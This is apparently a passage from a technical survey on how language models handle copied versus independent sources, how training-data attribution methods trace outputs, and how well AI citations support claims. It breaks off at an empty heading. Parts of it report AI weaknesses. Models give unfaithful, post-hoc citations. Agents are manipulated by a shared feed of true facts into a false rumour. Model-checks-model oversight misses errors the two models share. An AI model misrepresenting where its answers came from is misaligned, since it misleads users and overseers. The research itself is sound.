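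The note had no clear effect on the two smaller models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every statement, including the true ones. That is an overreaction, because three copies of a report are worth as much as one, and a single report without a note had persuaded it 64% of the time. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. A false note could therefore make it reject accurate news, and forged source labels are a problem in any system that relies on such labels.

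In a version of the prompt where all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the statements and phi4 accepted 62%, so the number of outlets affected both models. Attributing the copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered acceptance to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because identical text from three rival organisations looked suspicious. The two smaller models accepted statements less often with ten copies than with three, and the length of the prompt explains only part of this drop.

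The results hold even when the model isn't forced to choose between true and false. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it did so for 68% of the statements after one report and 4% after three copies.

### Removing the copies first

If a model does not discount copies, a program can remove them before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting statements into real news articles. They grouped the articles that appeared to be copies and showed the model one from each group. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9%. This figure overstates how well the method works, because the same program had identified those copies.

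Phi4 accepted only 2.4 percentage points fewer true statements, but Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer because it had depended on repetition to accept true statements as well.

In a simulation, a simple rule of accepting any claim that appeared in two separate groups let through 57% of the copied lies and only half of the true statements. The program recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so if somebody sends out ten, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. The missed copy then looks like a second source, so a liar benefits from sending more copies under this rule.

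Searching for shared five-word sequences fails to identify reworded copies. When Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite the same 200 articles, the program that used this method linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

They had more success with names, numbers and dates. A rewrite usually keeps these details, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to find another witness or a new figure. They classified a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were new. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. With the flagged reports removed, phi4 accepted 14% of the lies in reworded articles, down from 67%.

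But the test caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had reworked from a shared source, because journalists add details. A forger can add details too. When phi4 added invented details to its rewrites, the test caught 74% of the rewrites, and 34% of lies were accepted after filtering.

Colluding sources are still an unsolved problem. Two outlets can agree on a lie and then write separate articles without copying each other. phi4 accepted 62% of these lies before filtering and 61% after. The rule that requires two separate groups let through 99% of them.

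Hadith critics faced the same danger, so their definition of mass transmission requires people who could not plausibly have agreed on a lie. The articles alone are not enough to establish this. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the outlets, when they published and which errors they share.

### Recognising a shared source and discounting it

A model can recognise that two reports have the same source and still count both. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using medical research, where one clinical trial often leads to several publications. They asked GPT-5.5 which of the available reports was independent, and it answered correctly all ten times for each of three groups of publications. When asked in separate conversations to weigh the evidence, it gave a second report of the same trial too much credit in all five attempts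 for each group.

An instruction to group publications by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none in each of the later groups tested. The numbers are small, but GPT-5.5 made the error in every group, and so did some versions of two smaller models. GPT-5.5 had no trouble finding the information, so the failure seems to lie in using it.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this difference on a larger scale, with 500 scenarios and 13 models. In each scenario, sources disagreed and the model had to choose a side. The researchers then changed one feature of the sources and measured how often the model's choice changed. One feature was independence, meaning whether agreeing reports came from separate observations or from a single one that several people had relayed.

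Independence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time the researchers swapped the sources' track records, so perhaps the track records determined its choices in these cases regardless of independence. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no overall effect on its choices.

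These scenarios have no correct answer, so a larger shift is not necessarily better. A shift near zero is harder to defend, because it means the model gave relayed copies about the same weight as separate observations. How models weigh reports can change. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu added an explicit principle for weighing evidence to a structured list of the reports, the influence of track records on two older Qwen models rose by 39 and 47 points.

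### Why "count each source once" can hurt

Instructing a model to count each source only once is right for copies, but it wastes evidence when reports from the same source are partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured this loss in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*.

The researchers generated 2,976 cases, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact. In each case, two sources held beliefs about the fact that could be wrong, and each issued three reports that could misstate its belief. Any single report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source and gave the models all the relevant probabilities, so the models could in principle calculate the exact answer to every case.

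The table shows how much the correlation matters. The second column gives the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The third gives the probability of "yes" when all six reports are "yes" and the prior odds were even.

| Correlation within a source | Value of three agreeing reports | Probability when all six agree | Effect of the instruction on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
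|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.98 | −0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.89 | −0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.83 | +0.010 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | +0.030 |

Clemen and Winkler's formula gives slightly higher values for the two middle rows, 1.88 and 1.36, because it was made for numerical estimates and these are yes-or-no reports. Counting each source once gives a probability of 0.78 in every row. That is a serious mistake in the first row, where the reports are like those of three inspectors from one company who each measured a bridge separately. Counting the company once discards two of the three measurements.

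The researchers told the models to use only the earliest report from each source and measured how far this moved their answers toward or away from the exact probability. The score is the reduction in average squared error, so a positive number means an improvement.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost no error to begin with. They followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers got worse by 0.044 when the reports were independent but stayed the same when the reports were copies.

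Claude Haiku 5.5 had been giving too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, counting three copies as 2.9 independent reports. The instruction therefore helped when the reports were copies or close to copies, and hurt when they were mostly independent.

GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault and often repeated its starting probability. The instruction improved its answers by 0.014 when the reports were independent, although the model gave the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases. In nearly all of those 165, the rule's answer was the starting probability anyway. When the model departed from the rule, it tended to move closer to the exact answer.

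Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on how closely the reports are related and on what mistake the model was making before. At a correlation of 0.3, counting every report as independent produces a smaller error than counting each source once, but at 0.6 it produces a larger one.

Taking the majority view within each source is better than either at 0.3 and 0.6, because it makes some use of all three reports. The safest prompt was a note that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something. This note never raised the error by more than 0.0002 in the four models described here.

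These results depended on the researchers telling the models how strongly the reports were correlated. In a follow-up on the same 998 cases, they replaced the numbers with verbal descriptions. The number of answers that matched the exact probability fell from 998 for both models to 319 for Opus and 435 for Sol. Someone reading news stories has even less information, and has to estimate the correlation from the sort of evidence that hadith critics and textual critics collected.

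Shao and colleagues also discuss two related approaches. In *Copies or Sources?* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that telling models where reports came from sometimes reduced the weight the models gave to documents that were not copies, by up to 0.12 in log-odds, or about a tenth of the odds. *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous conference submission, does the discounting with a program outside the model, which measures how much the documents behind each answer overlap. This avoids the model's own habits, but the program can only account for overlap it detects.

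### When the witnesses are models

Developers often put a question to several models, or several times to one model, and take the majority answer. This helps most when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies and have different designs.

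GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, for example, come from different companies, but both reproduced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", and their agreement did not make the technique any more likely to exist.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share errors. For example, suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. If half of each model's errors instead come from a misconception they all share, a unanimous answer is right 86% of the time. Adding more models with the same misconception cannot push the majority's error rate below 10%.

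*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a more general version of this for agents that judge material through the same internal representation. Adding agents cannot reduce their error below a certain level unless the representation contains everything needed to decide the question. No statistic calculated from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, so somebody has to compare the answers with something outside the group.

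Asking one model to check another has a related weakness. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that a model is more likely to adopt an error from elsewhere if it was already inclined to make that error. The second model is therefore least likely to catch the mistakes it shares with the first. Tests that give a model arbitrary wrong answers can miss this, because an arbitrary error is rarely one the model was already inclined to make.

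Agents can also reach the same wrong conclusion because they have read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), researchers gave several agents a shared feed of true statements that suggested a false rumour. The group accepted the rumour more than half the time, both by majority vote and when another model reviewed its conclusions with access to the original material. The agents' explanations could differ but still rely on the same unverified connection, so different arguments did not imply separate evidence.

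Some of this dependence is measurable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent would have voted differently without seeing the other agents' messages. Votes that would have changed count for less, which gives an effective number of voters, much like Clemen and Winkler's effective number of reports. The test can detect agents that follow the others, but not agents that each learned the same misconception in training. *Beyond Majority Voting* proposes two voting rules that account for correlations between models' answers instead of treating every vote equally.

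A model summarising a report may also draw on its training. Bara points out that a model may correct or add to a text it has been told to paraphrase. If a chatbot summarises the newspaper article about the bridge and changes 1931 to 1913, the new date did not come from the article. The chatbot may have learned it from a copy of the town record, in which case the summary contains a second witness, or it may have made a lucky mistake. Telling these apart requires tracing the date back to the training data.

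## Tracing a model's output to its training data

When a chatbot answers 1931 without searching, the date comes from its weights, which were learned from its training data. Training data attribution means estimating which training documents caused a model to produce a given output. Researchers with full access to a model and its data can now do this for models with billions of weights, but the documents they find often don't state the claim the model made.

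### Cause, match and support

Saying that an answer "came from" a document can mean three things. The document may have caused the answer, so that the model would have answered differently if its developers had left the document out of the training data. It may contain the same words as the answer. Or it may support the answer, so that a reader could conclude from it that the answer is true. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution.

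Suppose a model answers "The bridge opened in 1931", and its training data include these documents:

| Document | Cause | Match | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two websites with the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A page with the same sentence about a bridge in another country | No | Yes | No |
| A guidebook that dates the opening to the year after the 1930 flood | No | No | Yes |
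| A list of the county's other bridges, nearly all from 1931 | Yes | No | No |

The two websites duplicate each other, so leaving one out of the training data doesn't change the model's answer. The training data also include the town record, and the model's answer varies between 1913 and 1931. The list doesn't mention this bridge, but it shifts the answer toward 1931 by making that a likely year for any bridge in the county.

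### How influence functions work

The direct way to test whether a document influenced a model's output is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, takes a full training run for every document tested. An influence function uses the trained model to estimate the effect of removing a document, without retraining. Statisticians devised the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

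Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss as low as possible, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Each document pulls the weights toward values that would lower its own loss, and at the minimum all the pulls cancel out. If one document disappears, the weights shift until the remaining pulls balance again. An influence function estimates this shift and its effect on the answer:

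change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) × ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*

- *f* is the quantity to explain, such as the model's loss on the answer "1931".
- *N* is the number of training documents.
- ∇*ℓ* is the gradient of the removed document's loss. It contains one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how the average loss curves as each pair of weights changes. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, turns the missing pull into a shift. The weights move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply.
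- ∇*f* is the gradient of *f*. The ᵀ means multiplying it by the shift, weight by weight, and adding up the results.

If the loss on "1931" would rise without a document, that document made the answer more likely.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the formula can be. Suppose nine people estimate the length of a bridge at 100 metres and a tenth person estimates 150, and the model learns the average, 105. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient for the tenth estimate is 105 − 150 = −45. *H* is 1, and *f* is the weight itself, so the formula predicts that removing that estimate will change the weight by −45/10 = −4.5. The true change is −5, because the average of the other nine estimates is 100.

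Language models don't meet the formula's assumptions, because developers rarely train them to a minimum and the loss surface has flat stretches and places that curve downward. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that for neural networks the formula approximates something other than leave-one-out retraining. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret an influence score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

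Retraining is an imperfect standard too, because its results vary from run to run. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) points out that an average over retrained models is not the only way to explain a particular model's behavior.

### Fitting the formula to a large model

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries. No computer can store that, let alone invert it, so every practical method uses shortcuts.

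*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to language models with more than 810 million weights. The researchers used EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. The largest model had 52 billion weights, according to Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. To save time, they could first use a word-based filter to choose which passages to score. Such a filter would miss a cause like the list of bridges, which shares no distinctive words with the question.

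TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced the same year, multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list of numbers. These shorter lists roughly preserve which gradients point the same way, and TRAK estimates the Hessian from them.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) combines several such ideas in a four-step method called TrackStar.

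1. Divide each number in a gradient by its typical size for that weight, so that a few unusually active weights don't dominate.
2. Shorten the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, as in TRAK.
3. Apply an approximate Hessian that discounts whatever the test questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
4. Scale every gradient to the same length, so that a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

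A passage's score for a question is the similarity between the passage's gradient and the question's gradient. Chang and colleagues computed gradients for all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion weights. The index took up 87 terabytes, but they could reuse it for every new question.

Reading such an index from disk is slow. In one test by Li, Le and colleagues (*LoRIF*, 2026), it took 96% of an earlier method's query time. They compressed the gradients further, which cut storage by up to a factor of 20, and applied their method to a 70-billion-weight model. The index for that model covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, a small fraction of what such a model sees in pretraining.

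### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on about 5,400 facts and compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that uses no information about the model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, scoring 0.687 to TrackStar's 0.338. A method scores 1 if its top passage always states the fact, and 0.5 if the first passage to state it is always ranked second. But TrackStar was better at finding passages that influence the model. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's top ten passages raised it by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%.

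TrackStar's top passage for the statement that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney was about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw. Its top passage for the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was a biography of a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. A model could learn from passages like these how such statements usually end, or which places go with which names.

In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's top ten sentences raised the probability by 0.90%, while sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%. In the same test, TRAK scored 0.401 for finding support when it had to pick out the right sentences from 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences.

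The effect of one extra training step on a passage is a questionable measure of whether a model learned something from it. If the model learned the passage thoroughly long ago, training on it again will change little, even if it was the original source. Chang and colleagues found that for facts appearing in 10,000 or more passages, fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact. They suspect that the model may have learned these facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training.

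The gap between influence and support narrowed as models grew from 154 million to 1 billion to 8 billion weights, and as training went on. In both cases, the passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on passages that state facts. The gap remained in the largest model, which is small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

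They also traced 1,592 answers that were marked wrong. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct, as when the model called the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. Far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was often guessing from partial information. An investigator would want to make the same distinction for the bridge, because the model could have taken 1931 from a page with the misprint or guessed it based on other bridges.

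### Checking the estimates by retraining

If a passage is estimated to be influential but doesn't state the fact, either it helped the model produce the answer in some other way or the estimate is wrong. Retraining can help distinguish these cases, but it takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) used full retraining on only four test samples.

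In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of influence functions in pretraining. They trained small models on whole corpora, then trained others without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they removed every sentence with either name. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model got about 660 right. Removing the sentences eliminated only 261 of these correct answers. The rest may have survived because the filter missed alternative names, or because the model could guess them from related facts.

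For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of these single mentions probably reflect how models learn which answers are common. Others seem to result from a flaw in the method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

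Dai and colleagues found good evidence that models can learn something from text that doesn't contain it. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained from scratch. For every pattern in all five models, this reduced accuracy more than removing similar random sentences did, by a median of 12 percentage points. Where they could make the comparison, it also reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern. The effect may be weaker for facts, because a single date appears in far less text than grammar does.

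Attribution can also find planted errors. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes training examples with false facts, such as ones that name Canada instead of Italy. Models retrained without the ten examples that attribution methods ranked highest for each name gave fewer false answers than models retrained after simpler baselines chose which examples to remove. But *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that no single method did best on all of the benchmark's tasks.

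### One fact in a thousand documents

Leave-one-out retraining works poorly for facts that appear many times in the training data. Suppose a thousand pages say that a bridge opened in 1931, and each gives the model an independent 1% chance of learning the date. The chance that the model learns it from at least one page is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. Removing any one page lowers this chance by less than one in two million, so every page looks irrelevant. The thousand individual effects add up to only 0.04 percentage points, although removing 900 pages would lower the chance to 63% and removing all of them would lower it to zero.

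The same problem arises with documents in a prompt. In 41% to 56% of cases in *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), removing one copy of a repeated fact wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects influence estimates. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to 50, all worded differently, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

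Part of the cause is that the gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next word, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*. At 99% confidence this factor is 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the calculation. Averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further.

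Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words). In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the share of documents found by a simple comparison of gradients from 0.01 to 1.00. The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark, where they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. It increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. These experiments used fine-tuning and one-token answers, so the benefit in pretraining is uncertain.

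Better scores help to find the documents that taught a fact, but they don't give the effect of removing all of them together. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influences, and that sum ignores overlap. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term:

effect of removing the group ≈ sum of influences + *u*ᵀ *K* *u* / (2*N*²)

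Here *u* is the sum of *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ* over the group, and *K* is the Hessian of *f*. Expanding the extra term gives one contribution for each pair of documents. This contribution is large when both documents would shift the weights in ways that affect the answer similarly. On six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected estimates followed the results of retraining much better than the plain sums did.

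The correction is still an extrapolation from the finished model. In the example of the thousand pages, a similar second-order term raises the estimated effect of removing them all from 0.04% to about 0.3%, but the true figure is almost 100%. For a fact this common, researchers would have to remove the whole group and retrain to measure the effect.

Measuring a group's influence also requires choosing which pages belong to the group. For the bridge, the natural choice is every page whose date derives from the newspaper's misprint, because none of them would give 1931 if the typesetter had set the date correctly. Leave-one-out retraining removes the newspaper article but keeps its copies, so the model still answers 1931. The article can therefore be the origin of the claim and still have almost no influence on the model. Gradients don't show which page copied which, so identifying the group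 still requires dates, shared errors and the other evidence that textual critics use.

### Searching the whole corpus for matching words

Finding training text that matches a model's output takes much less computation than finding the training text that caused it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the full training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that appear word for word in an answer. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that a search takes an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

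The search is fast because the data is sorted in advance. In effect, the program has a list of every position in the corpus, alphabetized by the text that follows each one. To find the longest match for the part of an answer that starts "bridge opened in 1931", the program looks up where those words would go in the list. Entries with the same beginning are next to each other, so the longest match must be at the start of one of the two entries adjacent to that spot. The program does one such lookup for each starting point in the answer, running many in parallel, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

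It then keeps the matches that are least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words. For each match, it fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if more than ten contain the phrase, and ranks them by relevance with BM25. If a thousand pages repeat "The bridge opened in 1931", a reader would probably not see the newspaper article.

Liu and colleagues describe the tool as a way to explore where a model may have learned a phrase. They warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. To start tracing provenance, a reader can open a matching document, check the context and often follow a link to the original web page.

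The tool misses anything that has been reworded, including the guidebook that dates the bridge by the flood. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same weakness with code. Renaming the variables broke long matches into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranked first.

### When the training data are secret

Someone outside the company that made a closed model can do almost none of this tracing, because influence functions need the model's weights and training documents, and OLMoTrace needs the whole training corpus. The developer could run either method on its own model, or train the model to name its sources. An outsider can search the web for pages that match or support an answer, but usually can't tell whether the model trained on them.

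Some researchers try to infer whether a sentence was in the training data from the model's loss, reasoning that a model should predict a sentence more easily if it was trained on it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this on two families of open models whose training data are public, so he could count the exact copies of each sentence. For ordinary sentences from novels, a small model's loss separated those in the training data from those that were not with a score of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentences with hundreds of copies were no easier to detect than those with fewer than ten.

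Famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83. But these lines were common in both families' training data, so he couldn't separate the effect of repetition from whatever else makes a famous line easy to predict. When he compared the same ordinary sentences across the two families, a sentence was only very slightly easier to predict for the family whose training data contained it more often. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and larger models memorize more, so their losses may reveal more.

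Outsiders could run the analysis on an open model, but the results may not hold for the closed one. Grosse and colleagues had to use models smaller than the assistant whose answers they were studying. Influence patterns changed a great deal with model size, so they weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

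## Whether a citation supports a claim, and whether the model used it

Outsiders can rarely trace a closed model's answer to its training data, but they can open the pages a chatbot cites. They can tell whether a page supports the claim by reading it, though they need an experiment to find out whether the model relied on the page.

### What it takes to support a claim

Researchers often judge whether a source supports a claim by a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed in 2021. A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "According to this source" in front. Human judges first make sure they understand the sentence in its context. If a user asks when a bridge opened and the model replies "In June 1931", the claim to check is that this bridge opened in June 1931. The judges then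 check whether the source supports the whole claim. A page that gives only the year does not meet the standard, and neither does a page about another bridge.

AIS doesn't test whether the source is right. Every copy of the newspaper's misprint supports 1931, so a model that cites one of them meets the standard. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports written by AI, the model that checks a report judges separately whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the claim is true. A citation still fails if its page doesn't support the claim, even when another page confirms it.

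Researchers score a whole answer on citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the percentage of statements needing a source that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose a chatbot makes four statements about a bridge, and each needs a source. It cites one page for the date and two for the toll, and all three support what it wrote. It cites a page that never mentions a flood for its statement about the flood, and it cites nothing for the builder. Two of the four statements are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%.

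In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

A model can raise its precision by adding citations only to its safest statements, which may be the least useful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer, three months, has no citation, while the same sentence has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", which give the reader no new information.

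### Answering first and finding a page afterwards

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the source supports the statement and also helped to cause it. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model already has an answer and then looks for a document that fits. A model that knows the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its weights and cite a document that says so. The reader would see the same answer and citation if the model had used the document. If the model only looks for a matching word, it may even cite a page about Berlin's nightlife.

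Some systems post-rationalize by design, because they write the answer before searching for pages to support it. Others retrieve documents, then write the answer and its citations together, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model that works in the second way and was specially trained to cite documents. They gave it 1,444 real user questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They took short statements with citations from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents, without any context to make them a claim. Then they asked the questions again.

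The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the doctored document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but never cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited the doctored document, which may differ a good deal from the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The passage that first backed the statement was also still in the context, so the model may have relied on it for the answer and added the doctored document as an extra citation. Such a citation is unfaithful, since two stray words can't have given the model any information, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the weights. Altering the facts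 in the documents tests that more directly, and when Abbas and colleagues altered dates, they traced a much smaller share of claims to the weights.

### Taking sentences away

Another way to test whether an answer depends on a document is to delete parts of the context and see what happens. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2024, does this many times at random. It splits the context into sentences, deletes a random half of them and measures how probable the model's original answer still is. After a few dozen rounds, it fits a simple formula to the results:

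log-odds of the original answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and *w*₁ is that sentence's score. A high score means the answer became much less likely without the sentence. The fitting procedure sets most scores to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

Random deletion handles repeated facts better than deleting one sentence at a time. Suppose two pages in the context give 1931 and either is enough to produce the answer. If each round deletes a random half of the context, both pages are missing in a quarter of the rounds, and each page gets half the score it would have had alone. But the score shrinks quickly with more copies. With four pages, each gets an eighth of the full score, which the procedure may round down to zero.

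Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, ask instead how little of the text a model needs to give the same answer. They work with journalists who are building a database of police use of force in California from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. A model may read a 35-page file and return one officer's name. Without knowing which text that answer depends on, a journalist would have to read the whole file to check the name.

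The program BLIP looks for a small set of sentences from which the same model gives the same or an equivalent answer. The set is minimal if deleting any one sentence from it changes the answer. The obvious method is to delete sentences one by one, keeping each deletion that leaves the answer intact. On a collection of scientific papers averaging 9,000 tokens, this took more than two hours per question and cost over 100 times as much as answering it. BLIP first makes a quick, rough cut, for example by ranking passages by relevance, and then removes whatever else it can without changing the answer. In total, this costs roughly as much as asking the original question.

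Lin and colleagues also asked models to name the sentences their answers came from. They used 500 questions from each of five collections, then asked each question again with only those sentences as context. GPT-4o gave an equivalent answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o mini 65% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%. These are old models, and when they failed, they may have pointed to the right place but left out a sentence that says who "he" is. Even then, the journalist would have to go back to the whole file.

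The sentences BLIP returns are guaranteed to be enough to produce the answer, but that doesn't show that the model used them. If four pages give 1931, BLIP can return any one of them, depending on the order in which it deletes the rest. Lin and colleagues have extended it to return several minimal sets, which would help here. If the model learned the date in training, it may give the same answer without any text. The minimal set is then empty, which is a reason not to trust any citation that came with the answer.

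### Quotation, compression and inference

A reader who has found the right sentence still has to see how the claim follows from it. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to show this. After each sentence of its answer, the model lists the source sentences behind it and labels each link as quotation, compression or inference. A quotation nearly repeats the source's wording, a compression condenses a longer passage, and an inference draws a conclusion the source doesn't state. If a guidebook says the bridge opened the year after the 1930 flood, then "The bridge opened in 1931" is an inference.

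The three labels come from *TROVE* (2025), a benchmark for tracing the sentences of a finished text to their sources. For the training data, GPT-4o proposed labels for existing answers and human experts corrected or discarded them. Wei and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 17,800 examples and tested it on 4,838 others. Another model graded the labels from 0 to 5.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
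|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

All four did worst on inference. Training tripled the small model's score there, but 1.40 out of 5 is still poor.

Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader penalizes an answer that lacks a kind of label present in the reference answer, so a model that finds the right sentence but labels the link a compression instead of an inference loses points twice. The line between compression and inference is partly a convention, and only GenProve had been trained on this one. GenProve's F1 score was 92.4% when Wei and colleagues checked only whether it had cited the right documents, and 51.2% when they required the exact sentences and labels. Rewarding only the labels during training raised the second figure to 60.3%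 but made the answers worse.

The weakness matters because inferences are the hardest claims for a reader to check. A reader can confirm a quotation by searching the page for a few words, but the same search won't find 1931 in the guidebook, and the reader may conclude that the citation is bad.

### References that don't exist

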